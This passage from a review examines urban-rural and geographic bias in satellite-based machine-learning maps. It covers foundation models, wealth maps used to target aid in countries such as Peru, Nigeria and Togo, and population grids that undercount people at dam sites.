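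Using many grids is relevant to comparisons of town and country because "urban" and "rural" are also just one way to divide a map. A model could score equally well in both and still fail in mountain villages. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. When Xie and colleagues trained with a single grid of four strips, the total fell only to about 1.355. On the unweighted F1 score, though, one grid achieved most of the improvement, lowering the total from 0.906 to 0.627, compared with 0.549 for all the grids. *B-Fair* (2026) also describes fairness verdicts based on one division of space as fragile.

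An urban-rural gap from a single training run could also be partly due to chance. Xie and colleagues trained the same tomato-mapping model twice and got almost identical overall scores, but the two versions did well in different places. This is a reason to average over several runs, as Zhang and Chunara did with five.

The method has a serious limitation for rural use, because the referee can't detect where the model is failing without labels in every cell. FairDCL requires only an urban or rural tag for each pre-training image. The California test also picked its training and test locations at random from the same area, so it provides little evidence of how the method would perform in new regions. *Referee-Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Locational Fairness* (2024) addresses that problem by adjusting a model to each new place with 5% of the local data, but someone still has to label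 that data.

*Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* raises another objection: a region can score badly because of scarce data, wrong labels or a change in conditions, none of which is necessarily unfair. The cause may not matter to a farmer with a bad crop map, but it affects the remedy. If the labels in a cell are wrong, raising the cell's learning rate makes the model fit those errors more closely.

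### Satellite foundation models

*FairRSFM* includes a method similar to the referee, called DBR, which adjusts how much each group counts in training. After every pass, it multiplies a group's weight by

1 + 0.5 × (average score − group's score) / average score

and then rescales all the weights. If the average is 40 and a group scores 30, its weight rises by 12.5% before rescaling. Across three foundation models and four datasets, DBR raised worst-group accuracy in all 12 combinations, while BOLP lowered it in at least three. Most of DBR's gains were two points or less, and the two largest, of 7 and 8 points, depend on a group with just 25 test images. Other methods sometimes gained more, but DBR was the most consistent. For someone who has labels from both town and country, reweighting looks like a safer first choice than deleting features.

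Another option is to add the missing images. The first version of *GAIR* (2025) was trained on a million street-view pictures from 688 cities, each paired with a satellite image. To reduce the resulting urban bias, its developers continued training on 200,000 satellite images balanced between urban and rural places, without street-view pictures. Accuracy barely changed. For crop types in South Sudan, for example, mean IoU rose from 55.53% to 55.70% with the simpler of two ways to combine images from different dates. The paper reports more even performance across regions, but it measured this on tasks such as estimating population density and recognising species, and it gives no separate urban and rural scores. It also doesn't test training on 200,000 extra city images, so the improvement could come from the additional training rather than the balance.

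More accurate foundation models don't necessarily perform more evenly across locations. *GeoBS* (2025) found that CROMA beat SatMAE on almost every test but had much stronger geographic bias.

Khot, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Applying foundation model embeddings towards urban livability evaluation*, added features from the foundation model AlphaEarth to a model that predicts official Dutch liveability scores. They tested it on three cities and on Beesel, which they describe as a rural community. None of the four places had supplied training data. With the added features, the typical error fell in all three cities, for example from 0.119 to 0.107 in Hengelo, but rose from 0.078 to 0.082 in Beesel. Khot and colleagues suggest that features learned mostly from urban data may not transfer well to rural places.

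That is possible, but the rise in Beesel is smaller than the variation between training runs, and adding features from two more foundation models lowered the error there to 0.073. Beesel also had the lowest error of the four places with every version of the model. But its scores may vary less, which would make them easier to predict, so the low error doesn't show that the model is better at assessing villages than cities.

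## Satellite wealth maps: ten countries and who would receive aid

Governments use wealth maps to decide where to send aid, so an error in a map can cost a village money. Aiken and colleagues made maps of ten countries and simulated an aid programme with each. In eight countries, rural places received slightly less aid than under a programme based on survey data, and in two they received slightly more. The maps were also worse at ranking villages against each other than at ranking places across a whole country, which probably costs poor villages more aid than the rural shortfall does.

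### From survey answers to a map

A wealth map starts with a household survey. Researchers combine each household's answers into a measure of wealth and average the results over each village or neighbourhood. They then describe the satellite picture of each surveyed place in numbers and fit a formula that predicts wealth from those numbers. The formula can estimate wealth wherever there are satellite pictures, including places no survey team has visited.

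Aiken and colleagues took their image features from MOSAIKS, a system introduced in *A Generalizable and Accessible Approach to Machine Learning with Global Satellite Imagery* (2020). MOSAIKS slides thousands of small random filters over each picture and records how strongly the picture matches each one on average, which gives 4,000 features for every square-kilometre tile. It computes these once, before anyone decides what to predict, so a user only has to download them and fit a simple regression. Because the filters are random, training can't have fitted them better to cities than to villages. Any gap between urban and rural results must come from the survey labels, the regression or what the pictures show.

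The regression needs some care, because there are often more features than places. Peru's survey covers 1,131 places, of which about 850 were available for training. With 4,000 features, an ordinary regression could fit those places perfectly and be useless elsewhere. Ridge regression reduces this risk by choosing the coefficients that minimise

Σ (true wealth − predicted wealth)² + λ × Σ (coefficient)²

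Aiken and colleagues chose λ for each country by trying different values on parts of the training data. A larger λ makes the coefficients smaller, which keeps predictions closer to the average, so the method itself adds to shrinkage toward the mean.

### Ten countries

For Colombia, Honduras, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines, the wealth labels came from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), an international programme that interviews households in small clusters. The DHS wealth index is based on household possessions. Aiken and colleagues built a similar index for Mexican municipalities, and used estimated consumption for India and household income for the United States. Each data source supplied its own urban and rural labels.

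Aiken and colleagues trained a model for each country on a random 75% of its places, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 such splits. This is an easier test than mapping a province with no survey, but they argue that it resembles how governments would use such maps.

The rank correlation between predicted and true wealth ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 across whole countries, from 0.51 to 0.74 among urban places alone, and from 0.40 to 0.82 among rural places alone. In every country, the correlation for at least one of the two groups was more than 0.09 below the national figure.

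Rural places were easier to rank than urban ones in seven countries, so these results don't support a general claim that satellite models rank villages worse than towns. The table lists the countries by the rural share of their places. The last two columns give the R-squared for a model that uses only whether a place is urban and for the satellite model. The first of these is the square of the published correlation between wealth and urban status.

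| Country | Rural share of places | Easier group | R², urban label only | R², satellite model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 30% | Urban | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Peru | 39% | Urban | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| United States | 42% | Urban | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Mexico | 56% | Rural | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Honduras | 56% | Rural | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Indonesia | 58% | Rural | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Nigeria | 59% | Rural | 0.32 | 0.65 |
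| Kenya | 61% | Rural | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Philippines | 64% | Rural | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| India | 94% | Rural | 0.12 | 0.52 |

In all ten countries, the group that was easier to predict contained more than half of the places. We would expect this if under-representation matters, because ridge regression minimises the total error, which gives the larger group more influence on the formula. But ten countries is a small sample, and the larger group may also contain a wider range of wealth, which itself raises a correlation. Training on equal numbers of urban and rural places, with the test places fixed, would help separate these explanations.

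### How much of the accuracy is urbanisation

Aiken and colleagues suggest that the maps work nationally largely because they separate towns from villages. Towns are richer on average in all ten countries, and they are easy to recognise in satellite images. A model trained to detect urban areas scored a random urban place higher than a random rural one 79% of the time in Mexico and 99% in the United States. A wealth model could therefore rank places within a country fairly well by detecting only towns, like the ten-place model described earlier.

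This explanation fits some countries much better than others. In Indonesia and Honduras, the satellite maps are in practice mostly maps of urbanisation. In Indonesia, the urban label alone explains 52% of the variation in wealth and the satellite model explains 58%, so the model accounts for only about an eighth of the 48% that lies within urban and rural areas. In Honduras, it accounts for about a fifth of the variation within those areas.

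In Mexico, by contrast, the label explains 26% and the model 66%, so the model accounts for more than half of the variation within groups. In India, it accounts for nearly half. Because 94% of the places there are rural, a model that couldn't tell villages apart would score badly nationwide.

Some of the drop within groups would occur with any model, because wealth varies less among villages than across a whole country. A government planning a purely rural programme should still expect the lower figure, because it has to choose between villages.

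### The simulated aid programme

The simulated programme gives aid to the fifth of places with the lowest predicted wealth. When it covered a whole country, it reached 54% to 71% of the places that were actually in the poorest fifth, depending on the country. When it covered only rural places, it reached 38% to 73% of the poorest fifth of rural places. The equivalent range for urban places was 46% to 65%.

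The next table shows the rural share of places selected in the national programme, first using survey wealth and then using the satellite map.

| Country | Rural share, survey | Rural share, map | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 97.4% | 92.4% | −4.9 |
| Colombia | 88.9% | 84.7% | −4.2 |
| Honduras | 99.7% | 96.3% | −3.5 |
| Kenya | 90.9% | 87.6% | −3.3 |
| Nigeria | 93.1% | 90.7% | −2.4 |
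| Mexico | 90.2% | 88.5% | −1.7 |
| Indonesia | 97.8% | 96.5% | −1.3 |
| India | 100.0% | 99.3% | −0.7 |
| United States | 50.0% | 52.1% | +2.1 |
| Philippines | 90.3% | 93.6% | +3.3 |

These differences are small in absolute terms. In Peru, the programme selects about 57 of the 283 test places, so the loss of 4.9 points means about three villages lose their aid to towns. The towns' share nearly triples, from 2.6% to 7.6%.

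Choosing the wrong villages is a bigger problem. Even in the best-performing country, 29% of the selected places don't belong to the poorest fifth. In Peru, towns make up less than 8% of the selection, so even if all of them were mistakes, most of the wrongly selected places must be villages chosen over poorer ones.

Nigeria's results seem to conflict. Aiken and colleagues list it with the Philippines and the United States as a country where the map ranks rural places as poorer than they are. This should increase rural Nigeria's share of aid, but the share falls from 93.1% to 90.7%. Both results can be true because the average ranking error covers all places, while aid depends only on which ones fall into the poorest fifth. The map could rank many middling villages too low and still place a few of the very poorest just above the cut-off. Honduras and Indonesia have a similar mismatch, with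 no significant average ranking error but too little rural aid. Judged by the allocation figures, which are the ones that matter for aid, Nigeria is among the countries where rural areas lose out.

### Why shrinkage alone does not misdirect aid

A model that minimises squared error shrinks its predictions toward the mean. If a hundred places look alike from above and their true wealth ranges from 2 to 6 with an average of 4, predicting 4 for each gives the smallest squared error. Since villages are poorer than cities on average, the models overestimated rural wealth and underestimated urban wealth in all ten countries.

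Aiken and colleagues name this as one cause of the missing rural aid, but uniform shrinkage can't produce that result by itself. Suppose a model moves every place the same fraction of the way toward the average:

predicted wealth = average + k × (true wealth − average), with k between 0 and 1

If the average is 6 and k is 0.5, a village with a true wealth of 3 is predicted to have 4.5, and a town with a true wealth of 4 is predicted to have 5, so the village still ranks as poorer. Every other pair of places also keeps its order, so the poorest fifth stays the same and nobody loses aid.

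The errors misdirect aid only if they shrink or reverse the estimated wealth gap between villages and towns. Suppose a village's true score is 3 and a town's is 4. If the model overestimates every village by 1 and underestimates every town by 1, the village gets a 4 and the town a 3, and the town receives the aid that should have gone to the village.

Random errors can also shift aid from villages to towns. Aiken and colleagues tested this by taking the true wealth of each place and adding random noise with the same average squared error as the satellite model. The noise was unrelated to whether a place was urban or rural, but in many of the countries it took more aid away from villages than the satellite map did. Suppose the 20 poorest places in a country are all villages, and a map replaces six of them with four other villages and two towns. The rural share of aid falls from 100% to 90%.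 It couldn't have risen, because villages already had all the aid. So where poverty is concentrated in the countryside, almost any inaccurate map will shift some aid to towns. The shortfalls in the eight countries are therefore weak evidence that satellite images themselves are biased against villages.

Reliance on urbanisation has the opposite effect, shifting aid from towns to villages. If a model can't distinguish a poor town from a typical one, it predicts typical urban wealth for both, and a village receives the aid instead of the poor town. In the Philippines, urban places make up 9.7% of the truly poorest fifth but only 6.4% of the places selected using the map, about a third less. Random noise would have shifted aid toward towns in both the Philippines and the United States, so something specific to the satellite predictions must explain why aid shifted toward villages.

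It is harder to say when this will happen. Aiken and colleagues connect it with a weak correlation between urbanisation and wealth, but that correlation is weaker in India and Mexico, where villages lose aid, than in the Philippines. They also tested whether rural areas received more aid in the splits where predicted wealth followed predicted urban status more closely. The correlation was 0.47 in the United States but below 0.2 everywhere else, and with 100 splits a value that low could easily be chance. A similar test of shrinkage gave a clear result only in Kenya.

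### Two kinds of recalibration

Aiken and colleagues tried two corrections that leave the model alone and adjust its output. *Mean recalibration* shifts all the predictions in a group by the same amount:

corrected wealth = predicted wealth + (true group average − predicted group average)

Both averages come from the training places. If the model overestimates village wealth by 0.1 on average, the correction subtracts 0.1 from every village's estimate. The correction often brought the allocation closer to the one based on survey wealth, and it raised the national rank correlation by up to 0.02.

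But mean recalibration always moves aid toward rural areas, because it widens the predicted difference between rich towns and poor villages. In the Philippines and the United States, where rural areas already received too much aid, it can make the error worse. In Mexico, it turned a shortage of rural aid into an excess.

A programme can instead use separate thresholds for urban and rural places. It uses the training data to estimate each group's share of the aid, then selects the lowest-ranked places in each group until that share is used up. In Peru, about 97% of the selected places would be villages. In all ten countries, this method brought the rural share close enough to the correct one that the remaining difference could be due to chance.

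That success is partly a result of how the test was designed. The training and test places came from the same random draw, so shares that were right for one were bound to be about right for the other. The shares could be wrong in a region where poverty is distributed differently. Separate thresholds are still the better choice for a national programme with a recent survey, since they correct errors in either direction.

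Neither correction changes the order of places within a group. A poor village that the map ranks behind richer villages stays behind them, so recalibration does not fix these ranking errors, which are the larger problem in the simulation.

Both corrections also require knowing which places are urban. When Aiken and colleagues predicted urban status from the satellite features, neither method reliably improved the allocation. They suggest that these predictions contain little information that the wealth predictions lack. Mean recalibration can fail in the places that most need correcting. The wealth model may overestimate a poor village with a dense, built-up centre because it looks like a town, and the urban detector may misclassify it for the same reason. Recalibration would then raise the village's predicted wealth when it should lower it.

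Governments usually have official urban boundaries, so this may not be a problem within one country. It is more serious for a map covering many countries, because they define urban areas differently. A common grid could help, but the UN's version depends partly on satellite images.

### Unequal errors among villages

A map could treat urban and rural areas equally and still be unfair to some villages. Kondmann and Zhu (2021) tested for this in *Under the Radar*, using data from 525,255 Indian villages and excluding cities. They examined whether errors depended on how many residents belonged to scheduled castes or scheduled tribes, two official categories of historically disadvantaged groups.

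Their models predicted the share of each village's households in poverty from its coordinates and the brightness of its lights at night. They were not very accurate. On states kept out of training, a linear regression had an R-squared of 0.19 and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had 0.32. More than a quarter of the villages had no detectable light, which left little to distinguish them by.

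To check for bias, Kondmann and Zhu matched each village that had an above-median share of scheduled-tribe residents with a village below the median that was similar in location, true poverty, electrification and population. They then compared the models' errors, and did the same for scheduled castes. More than half of all villages have no scheduled-tribe residents, so a village with any counts as above the median for that group.

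The models overestimated poverty in scheduled-tribe villages by 1.1 to 1.2 percentage points relative to the matched villages. They underestimated it for scheduled castes by 0.3 to 0.4 points. An aid programme using these estimates would therefore slightly favour scheduled tribes and slightly neglect scheduled castes. Kondmann and Zhu suggest that scheduled-tribe villages may have fewer public lights than equally poor villages elsewhere. Scheduled castes live more evenly among other people, and light from richer neighbours may make their villages look better off.

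With nearly 79,000 villages in the test, chance is unlikely to explain the bias, but it is small compared with the typical error for a single village, which was roughly 18 to 20 points, judging by the R-squared and the spread of poverty rates. General inaccuracy would account for most of the villages that such a map misjudges. The bias still matters because random errors partly cancel out over a whole community and a systematic one doesn't. An audit that only compared urban and rural averages would have missed the bias, since every place in the study was a village.

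### Maps that governments have used

In January 2021, Nigeria's government chose machine-learned poverty maps to guide an expansion of emergency cash transfers to the urban poor. Smythe and Blumenstock (2022) explain the choice in *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*. The latest DHS had visited only 13.8% of wards, the country's smallest administrative units. With the survey alone, the programme would have had to guess the wealth of the other wards or distribute money by larger, more mixed areas.

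The researchers tested the map against a separate survey of 22,110 households. Its correlation with surveyed wealth was 0.77 across all wards with data, and 0.76 in wards that the DHS had not visited. They then simulated a programme that pays every household in the selected wards. For a randomly drawn pair of one poor and one non-poor household, the map had an 87% chance of ranking the poor household's ward as poorer. The chance was 81% for the DHS with estimates filling the gaps, and 93% for a ranking by each ward's true average wealth. The 93% is a ceiling for any method that treats all households in a ward alike, because most wards contain both poor and better-off people.

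Smythe and Blumenstock also found no sign that the map increased disparities by gender or religion. But these accuracy figures cover the whole country, and the programme was for the urban poor. Aiken and colleagues found that satellite maps of Nigeria rank urban places less accurately than rural ones, so the map was probably less accurate for targeting the urban poor than for the country as a whole.

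Togo used a wealth map for a rural aid programme. According to J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, the Novissi programme first paid about 600,000 informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé. The government then wanted to reach the countryside, where extreme poverty is worst, but it could afford to help only the poorest people in the poorest of the country's 397 cantons, and it had no household data to identify them. Innovations for Poverty Action explains that researchers trained a model on a national survey to estimate the wealth of tiles 2.4 kilometres wide, using signs such as metal roofs. Mobile-phone data then helped to identify poor individuals. A design like this limits the damage from an inaccurate ranking of villages, because the map isn't the only basis for choosing recipients.

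A World Bank review covers these two programmes and one in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It also covers two later programmes, in Lomé and in rural Lilongwe in Malawi, which built the new methods into ordinary systems for delivering aid.

### Correcting shrinkage without new surveys

Shrinkage distorts estimates of what aid achieved, though it may not change who gets it. In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) trained models on about 69,000 survey clusters in 30 African countries. When true wealth differed by 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100, the predictions differed by 7.9 on average. If a road project raised wealth by 5 points, such a map would show a gain of about 4.

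The simplest remedy is to fit a straight line to predicted and true wealth in surveyed places that the model has not trained on:

predicted wealth = k × true wealth + m

and then to reverse it:

corrected wealth = (predicted wealth − m) / k

With k = 0.79 and m = 7, a village with a true wealth of 10 would have a predicted wealth of 14.9, and the correction returns it to 10. Dividing by k also enlarges the random part of every error, so the corrected figure for a single village may be less accurate than the original. The correction helps when averaging over many villages.

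A more elaborate method, Tweedie's correction, adjusts each prediction according to how common similar predictions are. Across administrative regions, it raised the slope between predicted and true average wealth from 0.83 to 0.90, where 1 would mean no shrinkage, and cut the average error from 2.67 points to 2.39. Anyone reusing the method should check the published formula, because it adds a term that moves high values down and low values up when the predictions are bell-shaped. Only dividing by k would reverse this, but the experiments set k to 1, so the division changes nothing. The reported improvement therefore suggests that the program did something different from the printed formula.

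Researchers can also penalise a model during training for errors concentrated in any one fifth of the wealth range. In the same tests this almost eliminated shrinkage, with a slope of 0.99, but R-squared fell from about 0.75 to between 0.67 and 0.70. An aid agency that only needs a ranking would be better off with the ordinary model. Correcting the predictions by reversing a straight-line fit wouldn't help the agency either, because that leaves every place in the same order.

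### Telling villages apart

Ranking rural places more accurately probably requires better data. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues compared models that used tabular satellite indicators, mobile-phone records, or both plus features from satellite images. The combined model found 55% of the 100 poorest small divisions, compared with 44% for the satellite indicators and 34% for the phone records. All 100 divisions are rural, so the combined model was better at finding poor rural places, but it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the phone records and how much from the image features.

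Phone records also locate people less precisely in the countryside, because they use the nearest tower and rural towers are further apart. Poor villages with richer neighbours may also remain difficult to assess. Errors were 10.8% larger in the third of divisions that differed most from their surroundings than in the third that differed least. Adding features that compared each division's satellite data with its neighbours' hardly helped.

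To protect privacy, the DHS moves the published position of each survey cluster by a random distance, up to 2 kilometres for urban clusters, 5 for 99% of rural clusters and 10 for the remaining 1%. A model may therefore learn to associate a village's wealth with an image of the fields next to it. In *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping*, Pettersson and Daoud (2025) tried to deal with this in 25 African countries by spreading each label over all known settlements where the survey might have taken place, but R-squared fell from 0.546 to 0.465.

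They suggest two reasons. Their list of settlements leaves out many places, probably the smaller and less accessible ones, and the method ignores the fact that surveys are more likely to visit large settlements. The weights may be a third reason. They make every point within 5 kilometres of the published location about equally likely, which puts a quarter of the true locations within 2.5 kilometres of it. But the DHS draws the distance evenly between 0 and 5 kilometres, which puts half of them there. Keeping the published location but giving the model information about nearby settlements worked slightly better. R-squared rose to 0.569, though the gain was smaller than the variation between test groups.

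Larger satellite models can reduce the number of labels needed. In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Tempov on three million pairs of pictures, each showing one settlement in two seasons, so that it would disregard seasonal changes in vegetation. In Malawi, after training on an old census, Tempov did about as well with only 144 newly surveyed places as rival models did with ten times as many. That could help countries that can't afford large rural surveys. Its R-squared across Africa was 0.63, but this figure combines urban and rural places, so some of it may again come from telling the two apart.

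A model can score well overall and still be very uncertain about a single village. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on African surveys and reached an R-squared of 0.75. For each place, they also calculated a range wide enough to contain the true wealth 90% of the time. The median range was 28.7 points wide on the 0-to-100 scale. Around the average place, a range that wide runs from households with basic floors and few possessions to households with televisions and refrigerators.

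Their solution, SAFE, uses the map only where it is clear enough. The programme pays places whose whole range lies below the poverty line, pays nothing to those whose whole range lies above it, and sends a survey team to the rest. A government first chooses what share of eligible places it is willing to miss, and the method adjusts the ranges to stay within that limit. In simulations for 17 countries, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible place than surveying everyone or paying everyone. It mostly paid poor rural areas directly and sent survey teams to many smaller cities.

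The limit applies to the whole country, not to urban and rural places separately. If 90% of eligible places are rural, a programme could miss 3% of the eligible rural places and 23% of the eligible urban ones and still meet an overall limit of 5%. In a country where most eligible places are urban, villages could be missed more often instead. Setting separate limits for urban and rural places would probably solve this, if each group has enough surveyed places to check the map against.

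## Population grids and building maps: rural people who are not counted

A wealth map can show an aid agency which villages are poor, but the agency also needs to know how many people live in them. If it has no recent local count, it may use a population grid, which divides a country into small squares and estimates the number of people in each. A 2025 study of places flooded by dams found that the main grids missed more than half of the people who had lived there. The grids probably placed many of those people in the wrong squares rather than leaving them out of the total, and only part of the error can come from models that analyze images.

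### Spreading a census over small squares

A census usually gives totals for administrative units such as districts. To make a grid, researchers give every square in a unit a weight and divide the total in proportion:

people in a square = people in the unit × square's weight / sum of the weights in the unit

The main grids differ in how they set the weights. Gridded Population of the World (GPW) spreads people evenly over each unit, without using images of buildings. GRUMP uses night-time lights to divide people between town and country (Lebakula, Sims and colleagues, 2025, *LandScan Global 30 Arcsecond Annual Global Gridded Population Datasets*). GHS-POP, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), puts people where software has detected built-up areas in satellite images (JRC, *GHS-POP R2023A*). Meta's High Resolution Settlement Layer (HRSL) works in a similar way but uses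 individually detected buildings.

WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton, trains a random forest on census units to learn how population density varies with features such as slope, roads, night-time lights and mapped settlements. The model then predicts a weight for each 100-metre square. LandScan, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, long relied on weights chosen by experts. *LandScan mosaic enables high-resolution gridded population estimates with explicit uncertainty* (Adams, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) reports that LandScan's latest version uses machine learning trained on the previous years' LandScan maps, so it may also learn their mistakes.

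Missed buildings distort a grid only if the model misses a larger share of them in some places than in others. Suppose a district has 9,000 people, three to a house, with 2,000 houses in a town and 1,000 in villages. If the model finds 70% of the houses in both, the villages still correctly get a third of the people. If it finds 90% of the town's houses and 50% of the villages', the villages get about 1,960 people instead of 3,000, and the town gets the rest. The district total is correct either way. In a district with no town, the grid would assign the people from a missed hamlet to other villages.

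### People who moved for dams

*Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen, 2025) checks the grids against non-census counts of people resettled for 307 large dams in 35 countries. Of these dams, 203 are in China. National dam authorities reported the counts, most of which come from surveys on the ground.

For each dam, the researchers laid the outline of the reservoir over the grid for a date five to nine years before completion and added up the people inside. Satellite outlines tend to be smaller than a full reservoir, so they multiplied the result by 1.23. A site counted as rural if it had fewer than 1,500 people per square kilometre. That is the UN's threshold for a city, so some of these places would count as towns under the UN scheme. They then calculated

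bias = (sum of grid estimates − sum of reported people) / sum of reported people

The number of sites differs between grids because only GHS-POP goes back to 1975.

| Grid | Sites compared | Bias, all sites | Bias, Chinese sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPop | 63 | −53.4% | −52.1% |
| GPW | 63 | −65.0% | −64.8% |
| GRUMP | 112 | −66.9% | −71.2% |
| LandScan | 63 | −68.4% | −68.5% |
| GHS-POP | 307 | −83.8% | −82.2% |

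GHS-POP gave the lowest estimate every time on the 33 sites that all five grids cover, so including older sites doesn't fully explain why it ranked last.

The order of the other four is much less certain. The formula adds up people across sites, so a few large reservoirs dominate the result. The largest site had 900,000 people, about a quarter of the total for all 307. When Láng-Ritter and colleagues left out the Chinese sites, WorldPop's shortfall grew to 71.2%, while GRUMP's shrank to 12.2%. WorldPop's grew because it had estimated the population at the largest Chinese reservoir very accurately. They recommend WorldPop for global work because it had the smallest bias, but that advice depends heavily on one reservoir.

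WorldPop's shortfall fell from about 80% for 2000 to 32% for 2010, while the other four grids showed no significant trend. But only six sites have 2010 as their reference year, and only one of those is in China, so WorldPop's improvement could easily come from the choice of sites. No site has a later reference year, so the study doesn't test the maps people use today.

### Missing or misplaced

Makers of several of the grids disagree with the study. In December 2025, Uhl, Thomson and colleagues published a reply arguing that the grids treat lakes and rivers as fixed and don't track buildings that have since been submerged. According to WorldPop's *Global Demographic Data* (2025), the group built its maps for 2000 to 2020 in 2018, when a reservoir completed in 2008 had long been full. Satellite data would show water where a village had stood, so the method would assign the villagers to other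 parts of the district. We can infer little from such an error about villages that still exist.

This explanation fits LandScan less well than some other grids. Oak Ridge makes LandScan every year from the data available at the time, so its 2000 map was probably finished before many of the later reservoirs filled, yet it still had a large shortfall. But there are other reasons to doubt LandScan's figure. The shortfall dropped from 68.4% to 41.9% when Láng-Ritter and colleagues used an earlier reference date, because one large reservoir left the sample. LandScan also estimates where people are on average over 24 hours, while the dam authorities counted residents.

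A second explanation is that dams flood valley floors, which people often settle more densely than the slopes above. Suppose a district has 10,000 people on 100 square kilometres, and 3,000 of them live in a valley of 10 square kilometres. Even if the census counted everybody, a grid that spreads people evenly across the district puts only 1,000 in the valley, a shortfall of 67%, and the other 2,000 in the hills. This could account for much of GPW's shortfall.

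In *Billions uncounted?*, Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) give further reasons why dam sites may be unusual, including steep land and closeness to water, which WorldPop's model uses as a predictor. They also point out that residents may leave long before a dam is finished. The Brombachsee project in Germany took almost 30 years, and the authorities bought up the settlements soon after it began. Using a date 10 to 14 years before completion hardly changed the results for the other four grids, so departures a few years early don't explain the gap. However, that check would miss early departures from a project as slow as Brombachsee.

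The defence of the grids also has a weakness. WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* reports that differences between the datasets largely disappear when the comparison extends five kilometres beyond the reservoirs. But the grids all start from census totals, so they would tend to agree over larger areas even if the census had missed many villagers. The resettlement counts can't show whether it did, because they don't cover the surrounding land.

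Uhl and colleagues estimate that misplacements caused by reservoirs affect less than 2% of the world's rural population. They also object that the resettled people make up less than 0.05% of the world's population. A sample that small could be very informative if the sites were random, but they aren't, as Láng-Ritter and colleagues acknowledge. In November 2026 the researchers added a note to Aalto University's *“Significant proportion” of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study*, saying that people mapped in the wrong place have not necessarily gone uncounted.

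### Census, spreading rule or image model

An undercount in a population grid can come from the census, from the rule that spreads census totals across the grid, or from the model that finds buildings, but only the last is a bias of image-based learning.

Láng-Ritter and colleagues suspect census errors because all five grids undercount people, but the flooding and the valleys could also affect all five. Censuses do miss people. *Global population data is in crisis* (Tatem and Espey, 2025) reports a likely undercount of more than 30% in South Africa's 2022 census, but that figure covers the whole country and doesn't show that villagers were missed more often than city dwellers. To isolate census errors, researchers would need an independent count of entire census units, where the spreading rule makes no difference.

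GPW helps somewhat to separate the other two. It doesn't use detected buildings, so its 65% shortfall can't come from a model that fails to detect village houses. GHS-POP does depend on such a model, and its consistently lower estimates at the shared sites are the best sign in this study that poor detection makes the shortfall worse. But some of the houses at those sites may have been under water when the satellite passed.

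Evidence from places without dams is similar. *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025) found that GHS-POP tends to overestimate the population of city centres and clearly underestimates that of outlying areas. The image model may be missing scattered houses at the edge. But GHS-POP also assumes that built-up areas are equally densely populated, so a centre full of offices and shops would get too many residents even if the model detected every building correctly.

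### Missed houses and false ones

Audits of building maps test the image model directly. The two important measures are recall (the share of real buildings that the map contains) and precision (the share of mapped buildings that are real).

Recall can be extremely low in the countryside. *Mapping the world population one building at a time* (2017), which introduced HRSL, compared three maps of a rural part of Malawi. Recall was 0.84 for HRSL, but 0.04 for the Global Human Settlement Layer (GHSL), the source of GHS-POP's built-up areas, and 0.06 for a third map. GHSL has changed considerably since then, and *From Footprints to Functions* cites research that found another old version detected rural settlements well. The results from a single district in Malawi are therefore a poor guide to GHSL's recall in general.

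Google and Microsoft publish outlines of individual buildings. Gonzales, who compared the two datasets in one urban and one rural area of Ethiopia, notes that both companies report a recall of roughly 70%, and that Microsoft reports a precision of 94.4% in Africa. At those rates, a map of an area with 1,000 buildings would include about 700 of them, plus about 42 things that aren't buildings. The companies' averages don't show how these errors are split between urban and rural areas.

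Rural houses can be harder to map because software can confuse buildings made of natural materials with rocks. Google gives each building outline a confidence value, and users can drop the doubtful ones. Gonzales kept only outlines that met Google's cut-off for 90% precision. If mud-walled houses tend to get lower values than concrete ones, a single cut-off will remove more real houses from villages than from towns. Separate cut-offs for villages and towns might avoid this, but someone would first have to check a sample of buildings in both.

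Building maps of the same place often differ. *Building footprint data for countries in Africa* (Chamberlain, Darin and colleagues, 2024) compares maps from Google, Microsoft, Ecopia and the volunteer-made OpenStreetMap. *A comparative assessment of global building and settlement datasets* (2026) puts the overlap between pairs of these maps at generally 0.40 to 0.60, on a measure calculated like intersection over union (IoU). At least one map in each pair therefore has substantial errors or gaps, but the overlap doesn't show which one.

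Building maps can also be less accurate in cities. Lahrichi, Allabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Global Building Area Estimation Products*, tested GHSL, Microsoft's TEMPO, the Global Building Atlas and Overture against buildings that people had outlined by hand around the world. Most of the four were significantly less accurate in densely populated urban areas. The test was of how well they estimated the area covered by buildings, not whether they found every house, so a model could get a village's built-up area nearly right by finding its large buildings and missing the small ones.

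There is little evidence on how many buildings in China are missing from building maps or wrongly shown on them. Meta's HRSL does not cover the country. Lebakula and colleagues list Google's map as covering sub-Saharan Africa and selected countries in South and South-East Asia, and say that Microsoft's omits large parts of many countries. The Chinese dam sites show how far off population estimates were in some valleys up to 2010, but they can't be used to measure the recall or precision of a building map. Photographs of rural Chinese houses could help measure recall if they had coordinates, since each shows a house that the map should contain.

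### What a wrong count does to a plan

The Na Hang reservoir in northern Vietnam displaced 4,000 people. It was the only Vietnamese site in the study by Láng-Ritter and colleagues, and the errors they list for the country imply that GHS-POP put about 240 people in the area and LandScan about 7,200. A relief agency planning for a flood in that valley would have brought supplies for 6% of the residents if it used GHS-POP and for 180% if it used LandScan.

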